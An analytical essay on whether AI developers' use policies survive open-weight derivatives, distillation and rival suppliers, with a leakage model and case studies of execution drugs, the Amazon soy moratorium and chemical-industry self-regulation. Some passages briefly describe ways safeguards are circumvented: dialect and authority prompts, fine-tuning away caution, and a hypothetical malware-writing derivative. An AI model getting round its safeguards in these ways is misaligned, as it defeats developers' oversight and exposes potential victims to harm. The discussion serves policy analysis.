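# Do AI developers' voluntary use restrictions still work when copies and open derivatives exist?

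## What a use restriction is and the four ways around it

A use restriction is an AI developer's rule against using its model for a stated purpose, such as building weapons, committing fraud or running a political campaign. Most large AI companies publish these rules under a title like "acceptable use policy" or "usage policies". Companies mostly adopt these policies voluntarily, and each policy binds only the company's customers and the people who accept its licence.

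On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released Inkling, a language model that anyone can download. The company wrote in its announcement, *Inkling* (2026), that it wanted people to "make it their own". Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated the same day, prohibits using the model to create malicious code. Suppose a stranger downloads Inkling, trains it on samples of working malware until it writes malware on request, and uploads the result to a public website under a new name. The company's rule still formally covers the renamed model, but the people who download that model may never have seen the rule, and the company may never learn that they exist. Whether the rule still has any effect depends a good deal on how people get the model.

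### Hosted models, open weights and what people make from them

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training that together determine what it produces. Inkling has 975 billion of them. A hosted model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, so users can send requests and receive answers but never get the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware.

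The developer of a hosted model can read requests, refuse them and close accounts. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that developers of open-weight models have few ways to see what happens when people run the model themselves or another firm hosts it. These developers also cannot undo a release, which Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published two weeks after Inkling, calls "irreversible".

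Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to change its behaviour, and it needs far less computing power than training a model from scratch. A derivative is any model made from another model's weights, whether by fine-tuning it, merging it with a second model, compressing it or adding components. Distillation doesn't require the weights. Someone collects a model's answers in large numbers and trains a different model on them to give it similar abilities. A distilled model is better thought of as a copy than as a derivative, since it contains none of the original's weights, but lawyers may draw the line elsewhere. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that "modification" has a fairly settled meaning for software, while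 for AI models the possible derivative works range from fine-tuned versions to models that others distil from the outputs.

### Terms of service, licences and pledges

Hosted models usually come with terms of service, a contract between the developer and the customer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, are part of such a contract. They prohibit weapons development, fraud, real-money gambling, political campaigning, academic dishonesty, unsolicited safety testing and several dozen other things. The contract binds anyone who uses OpenAI's services, but users have obligations only to OpenAI. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent letter is not a party to the contract and ordinarily cannot invoke it.

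That leaves enforcement to OpenAI, which can withdraw access or impose other penalties, and hears appeals. Until November 2022, it required developers who built on its models to register their applications. Since then, it has relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. It has also begun to require prior approval for companies that resell direct access to its models, presumably because a reseller stands between OpenAI and the end user. OpenAI may also grant particular partners "case-by-case exceptions" to its rules, each limited to an approved use and approved conditions.

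With open weights, the developer has no service to cut off, so it has to attach the rule to the file, through a licence or a use policy. A behavioural-use licence lets anyone use and modify a model except for listed purposes, and usually requires them to pass the same limits on to the next user. Thinking Machines Lab's policy is similar. It applies to the weights "and any modified version", and the company treats accessing, downloading or using them as agreement. A firm that builds a product on Inkling is responsible for what the product's users do with it. Nobody may disable the model's built-in safety measures to do something the policy forbids. The stranger in the example above has therefore probably broken the policy twice.

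In the company's view, the policy binds everyone who handles the weights, and each of them again owes that duty to the company. But the policy lists no penalties, only an address for reporting incidents, and the company would have to find an offender before it could threaten to sue. The lawsuit might also fail. Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright, on which these licences rest, protects model weights. Chae and colleagues add that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms shown only through a hyperlink when the user had no real notice of them. The policy therefore looks very hard to enforce against someone who gets the renamed malware model from a third party whose page doesn't mention Thinking Machines Lab. Licences of this type have nonetheless spread, though *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers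 still need tools to find out whether anyone adheres to them.

The loosest form of use restriction is a public pledge, in which one or more companies announce what they will not do or will not allow. Robot makers did this in an open letter about arming their machines. Sixteen AI companies did something similar when they adopted the Biden White House's voluntary commitments, which included a promise to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" of their models. According to Klyman, in a post also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, the commitments did not require any company to enforce its policy or to forbid any particular use. A pledge binds only its signatories, not their customers. The public has no contract to sue on, so the usual penalty for breaking a pledge is embarrassment. A signatory can bind its customers too by writing the pledge into its sales contracts.

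### What developers forbid, and what they disclose about enforcement

The most detailed count of developers' rules still seems to be Klyman's, which covers 30 developers' policies as of April 2024. Klyman, then a researcher at Stanford, read each policy line by line and found 127 distinct forbidden uses. Klyman counted a policy as covering a category only if their wording was similar. A blank therefore means that the developer did not name the use, but does not necessarily mean that the developer permits it. All 30 developers also banned unlawful content in general.

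Misinformation and harassment appeared most often, in 26 policies each, followed by privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children, in 21 each. Only nine developers named political content, eight named medical advice, and seven named weapons. The number of forbidden uses ranged from six at the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates to 69 at Anthropic, with 46 each at OpenAI and Cohere. The nine developers that restricted political content were all startups, while Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule.

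Developers of open-weight models prohibited slightly more uses on average than developers of closed models (24.5 compared with 20). Klyman offers several explanations: many open developers reuse standard licences with long lists, many others had no policy and so were left out of the average, and a developer that cannot enforce its rules against individual users gives up little by adding more. A long list is therefore weak evidence that a developer is strict.

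Klyman also gives seven examples of developers that released models with no use policy. The survey lists one of them, the French company Mistral, among developers with use restrictions too. Mistral's terms of service restricted how customers could use its models through its own service, but it released the weights of one of those models, Mixtral-8x7B, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limits on use. The restrictions therefore applied to Mixtral users only if they used the model through Mistral's service.

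Companies disclosed much less about enforcement. In the post, Klyman drew on the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring of what AI companies disclose. All ten companies in that edition published their forbidden uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced these restrictions, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, and again every one disclosed what it forbids. The index's five items on use policies cover who may use the model, what for, how the company enforces the policy, how often it does so, and how the rules differ by region. Every company earned the first two, but only Anthropic earned all five. OpenAI earned one of the other three, and Meta disclosed too little to earn any of them. In 2024 OpenAI had described its mix of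 human reviewers and automated classifiers, and the warnings, suspensions and bans that followed, but Wan and colleagues found the corresponding document for its 2025 model much sparser.

The scores describe large companies, and the results for individual models are different. Chae and colleagues found a use policy for 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models.

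### Four ways around a restriction

The most direct way around a use restriction is to break it on the developer's own service. A user can lie about the purpose of a request, or word it so that the model fails to refuse. Klyman cites experiments in which uncommon dialects and appeals to authority got past developers' safeguards, and others in which researchers used the developer's own fine-tuning service to remove the caution trained into a hosted model. Developers respond by banning the users they catch. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. That figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its general terms and its rules on which countries it serves, and because the count doesn't show how many people held those accounts or how many of them opened new ones.

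If the weights are public, a user can turn to a derivative. The malware-writing version of Inkling would be an example. Making a derivative takes some skill, but only one person has to do it. Everyone else can download the finished model, and the developer has no account to close.

A copy gives users similar abilities even if the original weights are never public. OpenAI warns in its usage policies that training on a model's outputs "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". It therefore forbids customers to use its models to prepare training data for a competing model, grade that model's answers or select its training examples, even on someone else's behalf. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this as a clarification of existing restrictions. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the rule as well as a safety one. In Klyman's survey, 16 of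 the 30 developers barred customers from building competing services. Stealing the weights would produce an even closer copy. In either case, the person who made the copy may have broken a contract or a law, but the people who later use it have no agreement with the original developer.

A customer breaks no rule by buying from an outsider, a competing firm that never adopted the restriction. In 2024, a campaign consultant turned away by OpenAI or Anthropic could go to Google or Meta, neither of which explicitly banned campaigning. Such gaps remain. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared five providers' terms and found that xAI, DeepSeek and Google had much shorter and vaguer lists of prohibited uses than the other two. Only xAI did not prohibit bullying, humiliating or shaming people. Better monitoring on OpenAI's servers would not stop a customer who has switched to xAI.

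### What it means for a restriction to survive

People who argue about whether use restrictions survive in such a market may mean quite different things by the word.

They may mean that the rule remains in the developer's written policy, which anyone can check by reading it. Some rules have been removed. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line that forbade "military and warfare" uses, and its current policies allow national security work after review. The published policy can also mislead, because, as Klyman warned, developers may negotiate private contracts with looser terms that regulators and the public don't see.

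They may instead mean that the product's users obey the restriction. Klyman expects a fair amount of obedience even without enforcement, because companies fear legal trouble and most individuals don't want to make the forbidden content. That expectation seems plausible, but it is not a measurement. Even if it is right, a rule changes nothing for people who never wanted to do what it forbids.

In the most demanding sense, a use restriction works if it makes the forbidden outcome rarer, whether that is phishing letters, armed robots or fake nude images of real people. No developer can establish this from its own records, because the outcome may come from any supplier. Suppose a thousand people a month ask a hosted model to write phishing letters, and the developer refuses them all. If 900 of them then get their letters from a derivative or a rival, 100 fewer people send phishing letters, and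 if all thousand do, the number doesn't fall. In both cases, the hosted model's users comply fully and the developer's enforcement figures are the same.

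## Leakage: how much refused demand goes to another supplier

Leakage is the share of refused demand that another supplier, or another version of the same product, meets instead. If a developer refuses to provide phishing letters to 1,000 people and 900 of them get the letters elsewhere, leakage is 90%.

### Counting the uses that a restriction prevents

Most restrictions cover only part of a market, and refusals sometimes fail, so an estimate needs more than the leakage rate:

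uses prevented = N × s × b × (1 − L)

Demand for the forbidden use, N, is the number of times it would happen if no supplier restricted it. A share s of that demand would have gone to signatories, the firms that adopted the restriction, and they block a fraction b of that share. Leakage, L, is the fraction of blocked uses that happen anyway through another supplier. If N is 1,000 uses a month, s is 0.7 and b is 0.8, signatories block 560 uses a month. If L is 0.9, 504 of those happen anyway and the restriction prevents 56. If L is 0.3, it prevents 392.

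When leakage is high, better enforcement achieves little. With L at 0.9, signatories would prevent 56 uses by blocking 80% of forbidden uses and 70 by blocking all of them. If they still blocked 80% but L fell to 0.8, they would prevent 112. But a developer has the most control over b, while L depends mainly on other firms. When a large outsider adopts the restriction, s rises, and L probably falls because refused customers have one fewer place to go.

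The formula assumes that a substitute use does as much harm as the original, but a phishing letter from a weaker model may fool fewer people. If a substitute use does only a fraction q of the harm, L × q replaces L in the formula. With L = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the restriction reduces harm as much as preventing 308 uses a month would, even though only 56 fewer letters go out. But q can also be greater than 1. If the substitute does 20% more harm than the original and L is still 0.9, L × q is 1.08, and the restriction adds as much harm as 45 extra uses a month would.

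Leakage also changes over time. Suppose that no substitute exists at first and a perfect one appears after six months. The restriction prevents 560 uses a month until then, or 3,360 in total, and none afterwards. A permanent restriction with 90% leakage would take five years to prevent as many. This assumes that people refused during the six months don't make up for the missed uses later. If they do, the restriction only postpones the harm. The delay may still be very useful if email providers spend it improving their filters, but it is much less useful if nobody prepares.

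### Where the idea comes from

Economists have long used "leakage" in debates about climate policy. If one country taxes carbon emissions, a steelmaker may move production to a country that doesn't, and some of the emissions move with it. The leakage rate is usually the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the fall at home. Leakage can occur even if no factory moves, because when the taxed country burns less oil, the world price drops and other countries burn more.

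Prices can also limit leakage. When one steelmaker turns a buyer away, demand rises at the others, which may raise their prices, and some buyers then give up. This effect is probably weaker for AI, because a large provider can answer another thousand requests at about the same price, and a model that is free to download stays free however many people want it. If the same share of suppliers signed on to a restriction, leakage would therefore probably be higher for AI models than for most physical goods.

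People who argue about releasing model weights make a similar comparison, which they call "marginal risk". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an open-weight model by the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of this test. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, examines existing defences, gives evidence of the additional risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. For phishing, the analyst would ask how many fraudulent messages people already receive, how many are stopped by filters, and whether the new model would get more of them through.

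Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that the research available in early 2024 was not good enough to characterise the marginal risk. Models have improved a lot since then, so this conclusion shouldn't reassure anyone about current ones.

If a model adds little to what is already available, its marginal risk is low and leakage is high, because users its developer refuses can get much the same thing elsewhere. Both measures therefore depend partly on how far open-weight models trail hosted ones. Both also have the weakness of taking everyone else's behaviour as given. Ten developers could each release a model slightly better at writing malware than the last, and each could truthfully report a small marginal risk, although together they had made a large difference. Each could also truthfully say that its refused customers would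 go to the other nine, but if all ten refused, those customers would have far fewer options. So a high L for one firm acting alone is poor evidence about what a joint restriction would do, although it does give each firm less reason to join one.

### Execution drugs

Most American executions are by lethal injection, and the companies that make the drugs have tried to keep them out of prisons. This is a good test of the formula because nearly the whole industry took part and the number of executions is public.

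Drug makers' requests did little to stop states from getting drugs for executions. *Lethal Injection Then and Now* (Lain, 2026) reports that Abbott Laboratories wrote to state prison departments in 2001 asking them not to use its anaesthetic, sodium thiopental, for executions, but loose distribution systems let states keep getting such drugs. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2011) says states ignored a similar request in March 2010 from Hospira, by then the only approved American maker of the drug.

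Supply became scarce after European governments intervened. Hospira wanted to move production to Italy, but officials there demanded a guarantee that none of the drug would reach executioners. Marris reported in *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* that the company couldn't give one and stopped making the drug. Britain banned exports of it to the United States after learning that a London business was selling it to American states, and the European Union imposed wider export controls in December 2011. The major manufacturers then set up controlled distribution, with end-user agreements meant to keep their products away from executioners. Pfizer was the last to do so, in 2016. The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (2016) notes that Pfizer acted after buying Hospira and had never been known to supply executions itself.

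By 2016, then, s was close to 1 for drugs from approved manufacturers. States still found ways around the restriction.

Some states lied to the sellers, which lowers b in the formula. Lain writes that about half a dozen states obtained drugs by deception. In 2017 the distributor McKesson sued Arkansas, alleging that the prison department had ordered a drug under its medical director's licence and had it sent to a health-care facility so that the purchase would look medical. A trial judge ordered the state not to use the drug, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the order, and Arkansas executed four prisoners in eight days. In 2018 the manufacturer Alvogen sued Nevada, and a court barred the state from using its drug in a planned execution. Nevada's lawyer told the court that the death penalty was "effectively dead" if companies could bring such suits, but that has not proved true nationally.

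Other states found new suppliers, which is leakage in the ordinary sense. Many went to compounding pharmacies, which mix small batches of drugs to order and escape much of the federal regulation that applies to manufacturers. *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate* (Berger, 2020) also describes purchases from a vendor operating out of a London driving school, and $54,400 that Nebraska sent to a salesman in India for drugs that never arrived. The Texas Tribune (2014) reported that when the names of some compounding pharmacies supplying Texas became public in 2013, they stopped supplying the drugs and asked for them back. States responded with secrecy laws. KFF Health News' *States Try to Obscure Execution Details as Drugmakers Hinder Lethal Injection* reports that more than a dozen states have such laws. An ordinary customer can't pass a law to protect its alternative supplier,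 so leakage to compounding pharmacies may have been unusually easy to sustain.

States also changed the drugs or the method. Berger reports that Arizona, Ohio and Oklahoma badly botched executions with new drug combinations in 2014 and then stopped executions, at least for a time. Idaho authorised firing squads after failing to obtain pentobarbital for an execution in December 2022, according to Route Fifty's *States Grapple with the Death Penalty* (2023). Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024, and by the end of 2025 Louisiana had followed and Arkansas had approved the method (The Intercept, 2025). Boynton (2025) argues in *The Surprising Cause of Increasingly Horrific Executions* that methods have grown crueller partly because abolitionists succeeded. If so, q is greater than 1 for prisoners who die by the newer methods.

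Executions fell from 52 in 2009 to 28 in 2015 and stayed below 30 a year through 2024, but the restriction may not account for the whole decline. Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Anti-Death Penalty Activists Have Helped Reduce Executions across the Country* (2016) attributes the drop through 2015 partly to activists and the drug shortage. Verdict's *The Dreadful Failure of Lethal Injection* (2021) attributes the fall mainly to the breakdown of lethal injection, as states improvised with new drugs and more executions went wrong.

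But executions were already falling before the drugs became scarce. They fell from 98 in 1999 to 52 in 2009 and 28 in 2015, or by about four and a half a year before the shortage and four a year after. Both falls were nearly a half, but the second took six years instead of ten, so it was faster in percentage terms. Even 2009 may be a misleading starting point. Berger notes that court challenges had held up executions in the mid-2000s, and states may have been working through a backlog.

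Demand, the N of the formula, was shrinking too. Texas juries imposed about 34 death sentences a year in the 1990s and between two and seven a year from 2015 to 2019. National support for the death penalty fell from more than 70% in the 1990s to 49% in 2016. Berger considers lethal injection problems a significant cause of the decline in executions, but one that interacted with other causes. Botched executions weakened public support, and weaker support gave companies and doctors more reason not to take part. Berger also suspects that states exaggerated their difficulties. Officials had little reason to search hard for drugs where support for executions was lukewarm.

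The differences between states are perhaps more informative than the national total. Texas executed 120 people during the 2010s, all by lethal injection, and was still using pentobarbital in November 2026, as Miller and Mesa (2026) reported in *Map of States With Most Executions*. South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and 2024, which officials blamed on the shortage of drugs. The manufacturers' rules were the same in both states, but leakage was apparently close to total in Texas and close to zero in South Carolina for those thirteen years. South Carolina then resumed executions. JURIST's *1,600th modern US execution carried out as death row population continues decline* (2024) reports that Utah and Indiana also resumed, each after more than a decade. In these three states, the restriction seems to have delayed executions until a substitute arrived, although some prisoners will have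 died of other causes or won appeals in the meantime.

In 2025 the national total of executions jumped to 47, the highest since 2009. The director of the Death Penalty Information Center, a research organisation, attributes the increase to pressure from the Trump administration and the willingness of some state officials to go along with it (Lotz, *America is seeing an uptick in executions*, 2026). Florida alone accounted for 19. The other states carried out 28, according to the centre's *New Report Examines Florida's Unprecedented Execution Pace and Trends in 2025*, close to the 25 carried out nationwide in 2024. Florida then set a state record of 20 in November 2026 (*Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year*, 2026), so drug supply evidently didn't stop a governor who wanted many executions.

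None of these accounts isolates the drug makers' effect, so any value for L would be a guess. Most likely, the drug makers prevented or delayed a fair number of executions in states that weren't trying very hard to carry them out, and few in states that were. Similarly, an AI developer might expect casual users to give up after a refusal and determined ones to look elsewhere. Refusals would then do little good if determined users cause most of the harm.

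### The Amazon soy moratorium

Researchers have measured leakage much more carefully in the soy trade. In 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking Cargill, Bunge and ADM, three American commodity traders, to deforestation in the Amazon. Within months two Brazilian trade associations, whose members handled 90% of the region's soy trade, announced that those members would stop buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. These companies are buyers, so a farmer they refuse looks for another buyer, and leakage is forest clearing that happens anyway or moves elsewhere.

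Only 1.4% of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon broke the rule. This high compliance doesn't show that the rule saved any forest, though, because deforestation had begun to fall before 2006 and the government was cracking down on it at the same time.

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, tried to separate these causes. They used satellite-based maps to determine whether and when forest disappeared at points two kilometres apart, from 2002 to 2016. Using a method called triple differences, they simultaneously compared the years before and after the moratorium, land suitable for soy with land that wasn't, and the Amazon with the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna region, where the moratorium didn't apply. A government crackdown across the Amazon should slow clearing there on both kinds of land. A fall in the price of soy should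 slow clearing of soy land in both regions. Only the moratorium should slow clearing specifically on soy land in the Amazon.

After 2006, the yearly deforestation rate in the Amazon fell by 0.98 percentage points more on soy-suitable land than on other land. In the Cerrado, the difference was 0.42 points, presumably because of prices, policy or other causes common to both regions. Subtracting the Cerrado figure leaves 0.56 points. The full statistical model, which pools data from both regions and controls for other differences, gives 0.66 points, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.32. By this estimate, the moratorium reduced deforestation on soy-suitable land by 35% and saved 18,000 square kilometres of forest in ten years, give or take 9,000.

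That is a large effect with a wide margin of error. It accounts for only about a quarter of the total fall in deforestation on such land, which fits the view of PROFOR, a World Bank forest programme, that the moratorium contributed "only modestly" to the overall decline.

Monitoring made a large difference. The traders, environmental groups and government agencies that ran the moratorium checked satellite images of the main soy-growing areas and gave traders a list of farms that had broken the rule. A public land registry helped them identify each farm's owner. Heilmayr and colleagues found no measurable effect in areas with neither the monitoring nor the registry, but the deforestation rate fell by 1.53 points in areas with both. In the formula, b depended on whether anyone could detect violations and trace them to a farm, even though 90% of the market had signed up everywhere.

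Heilmayr and colleagues also looked for displacement in several places. Clearing of soy land did not rise in the parts of the Cerrado nearest the Amazon relative to parts further away, as it should have if farmers had moved across the boundary. Clearing for other purposes, such as cattle ranching, showed no significant increase that would suggest ranchers were moving into the forest to make room for soy. Clearing also did not rise in unmonitored parts of the Amazon or on the unplanted land of soy farms.

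One reason may be that farmers could obey the rule and still expand. PROFOR considered leakage unlikely because so much cattle pasture was suitable for soy, and the area planted with soy in the Amazon nearly tripled under the moratorium. People who want a forbidden service from an AI model don't always have a permitted alternative that serves them as well.

These tests covered the Amazon and its surroundings, and Heilmayr and colleagues say they can't rule out more distant or indirect displacement. In *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, Villoria, Garrett and Carlson estimate that existing and proposed zero-deforestation policies in the soy sector have leakage within Brazil of 43–50% of the deforestation avoided. They found that leakage to other countries was less than 3%, because the soy production that moved abroad went to existing American farmland.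 The two results don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different areas and different sets of policies. As a rough illustration, 43–50% leakage would reduce the moratorium's 18,000 square kilometres of avoided deforestation to between 9,000 and about 10,300, which is still a large amount.

The soy moratorium has effectively ended, twenty years after it began. Mato Grosso and other soy-producing states passed laws withdrawing tax benefits from traders whose environmental commitments went beyond the law, and Brazil's antitrust agency investigated whether the signatories had acted as a cartel. *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, by Rausch, Reis and colleagues, reports that most traders left in early 2026. On 12 August the Supreme Court upheld the state laws and also found the moratorium constitutional (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall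 of Amazon soy moratorium*). The court also ended all the cases about the moratorium, including those at the antitrust agency, according to O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026). The traders' association welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense.

Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the moratorium to cause at least 14,000 square kilometres of additional deforestation over ten years. They applied the 0.66-point estimate to recent deforestation rates, so the figure has the same margin of error and assumes that the effect will simply reverse. Two of the six authors work for Greenpeace and WWF, which campaigned to keep the moratorium. Even so, low leakage doesn't make a voluntary restriction secure. The moratorium collapsed after state governments made it expensive to be a signatory.

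### Refusing when someone else will supply

A company may have good reason to refuse even if leakage is 100%. When Britain stopped exporting execution drugs, its business secretary said that "the state should never be complicit in judiciary executions". This is an objection to Britain taking part, so it applies even if an American prison finds the drug elsewhere. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related point in 1973 with the example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought that this didn't settle whether George should accept, because people have a special responsibility for their own actions.

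Many drug companies seem to have reasoned roughly this way, with commercial motives mixed in. They generally took no position on the death penalty and objected only to the use of their own products. Lain reports that an investment firm sold $70 million of shares in the manufacturer Mylan when Mylan couldn't guarantee that its drugs would stay out of executions. A company with this aim needs to know how often its own product still reaches an execution chamber, rather than L. It would count the Arkansas executions as a failure even if the state could have bought the same drug from someone else.

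All of this may justify the refusal, but it doesn't show that the restriction works. If every refused customer gets an equally good phishing letter from another model, the developer has avoided writing the letters, but the victims lose just as much money. Avoiding complicity may be reason enough to refuse, though that argument is harder to rely on when q is greater than 1, because the refusal then leaves the victims worse off. A developer that presents its refusals as protection for the public is making a claim about outcomes and needs some evidence about L to support it.

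## Free-riding: firms that stay out and firms that sign and do little

When a firm refuses a customer who then buys from a competitor, the competitor gains a sale. Higher leakage therefore makes a restriction more profitable for the firms that never adopt it. Economists say a firm free-rides when it benefits from other firms' restraint without bearing the cost. A firm can free-ride on a pledge by staying out of it, or by signing, collecting the good publicity and carrying on much as before.

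### Ten firms and a pledge

Suppose ten equal firms each earn 10, say $10 million a year, from a use that a pledge would forbid. A firm that signs stops serving that use and earns nothing from it. Leakage is 90%, and the outsiders share the refused customers equally. If k firms sign, each outsider earns

10 + (0.9 × 10k) ÷ (10 − k)

When seven firms sign, they refuse 70 units of business, and 63 of those units move to the three outsiders. Each outsider then earns 31 units, about three times as much as before the pledge.

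If one of the seven signatories leaves, it earns 23.5, less than the 31 that each outsider earned before, because less business is refused (54) and four outsiders share it instead of three. If one of nine signatories leaves, it earns 46.

| Signatories | Forbidden business that continues (out of 100) | Each outsider earns | A signatory that leaves would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
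| 5 | 95 | 19 | 16 |
| 7 | 93 | 31 | 23.5 |
| 9 | 91 | 91 | 46 |
| 10 | 0 | (no outsiders) | 91 |

The first nine firms to sign stop only 9% of the forbidden business, and the tenth stops the other 91%. But the tenth firm also earns the most by staying out.

The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic, since a single outsider might not win nine-tenths of the customers everyone else refuses. Lower leakage greatly reduces the temptation to leave. At 30% leakage, a firm leaving a group of seven would earn 14.5, and a firm leaving a group of ten would earn 37. With no leakage, a leaver would get back only its original 10.

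### What holds a group together

Economists worked out when a group is stable by studying cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) analysed an industry in which some firms hold back output to raise the price, while the others sell as much as they like at the higher price. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. In both cases, the firm takes into account how its own move would change the price.

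D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists in this model if the number of identical firms is finite, even though outsiders always earn more than members. When a member leaves, the price falls, and at some size of cartel the loss from the lower price outweighs the gain from selling more.

But the stable cartel may be too small to achieve much. In the paper's numerical example, only a cartel of three is stable, no matter how many more firms the industry has. With ten firms, the example's equations imply that the cartel raises both the price and its members' profits by about 2%, and raises outsiders' profits by nearly 5%.

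A use restriction is harder to sustain than a cartel because cartel members sell at a higher price, whereas a firm that refuses to sell surveillance tools gains nothing when their price rises. In the ten-firm game, no group is stable unless membership brings some other benefit, R. Members stay if R is at least what they would earn by leaving, and outsiders stay out if R is no more than what they already earn. If R is 25, a group of seven is stable, because a member would get only 23.5 by leaving and an outsider would have to give up 31 to join. If R is 20, the stable group has six members. Keeping all ten firms in the group requires an R of 91, more than nine times what each firm originally earned from the forbidden use.

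Part of R may be reputation, if customers or employees prefer a firm that has signed. Part may come from buyers, such as a government that awards contracts only to signatories. Sanctions make it less profitable to be an outsider. A fine of 10 on every outsider would cut a leaver's earnings from 23.5 to 13.5, and an R of 13.5 would then be enough to keep seven firms in the agreement. Buyers can also push against use restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

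*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied the same stability conditions to countries, which no outside authority can force to keep a treaty. Barrett found that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. The usual remedy is a sanction such as a trade restriction, but *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warns that strong trade restrictions may not be credible, presumably because they also hurt the countries that impose them.

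Barrett also argues that a treaty has to enforce compliance as well as participation, and the same is true of a pledge. Suppose one of the seven signatories secretly keeps serving the forbidden use. It earns the same 23.5 as a leaver but also keeps R until somebody notices. If it loses only R when exposed, it has no incentive to cheat only if R times the chance of exposure is at least 23.5. With R at 25, that chance has to be at least 94%. With a 50% chance of exposure, R has to be at least 47. Without monitoring, a pledge may therefore keep its members but change very little.

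### Responsible Care

The chemical industry is probably the best-studied case of firms that signed and did little. In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

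The programme had six codes containing over 100 management practices, but each firm set its own pollution targets. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to verify, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program*, tested whether the program worked. They followed 3,606 American plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions of 246 chemicals from a federal register and weighted each chemical by toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

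Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large firms and firms with well-known names. This makes sense if membership works as a kind of insurance, since a heavily polluting firm with a famous brand has the most to lose from public anger.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on King and Lenox's scale, or about a ninth of a standard deviation of the yearly changes. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during this time. But after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, compared with 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it.

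The study found no sign that membership helped, but its evidence that membership made things worse is fairly weak. In a comparison of each firm with itself over time, the gap remained negative but was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction.

Firms choose whether to join, so if those that find it hard to cut pollution are keener to do so, members will look bad even if the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used conditions at a firm's other plants to isolate the effect of membership. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join Responsible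 Care, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too, but that pressure shouldn't directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes. Comparing plants whose membership differs because of such pressure is therefore closer to a fair experiment.

By this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent non-member plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so joining cancelled roughly four years of progress. The exact figure deserves some caution, because an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found a 7–9% increase in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither paper found that the programme made the average member plant cleaner.

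The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, also found a reduction, but a much smaller one of 0.66. A likely explanation is that firms followed the parts of the code that served their own interests. An explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

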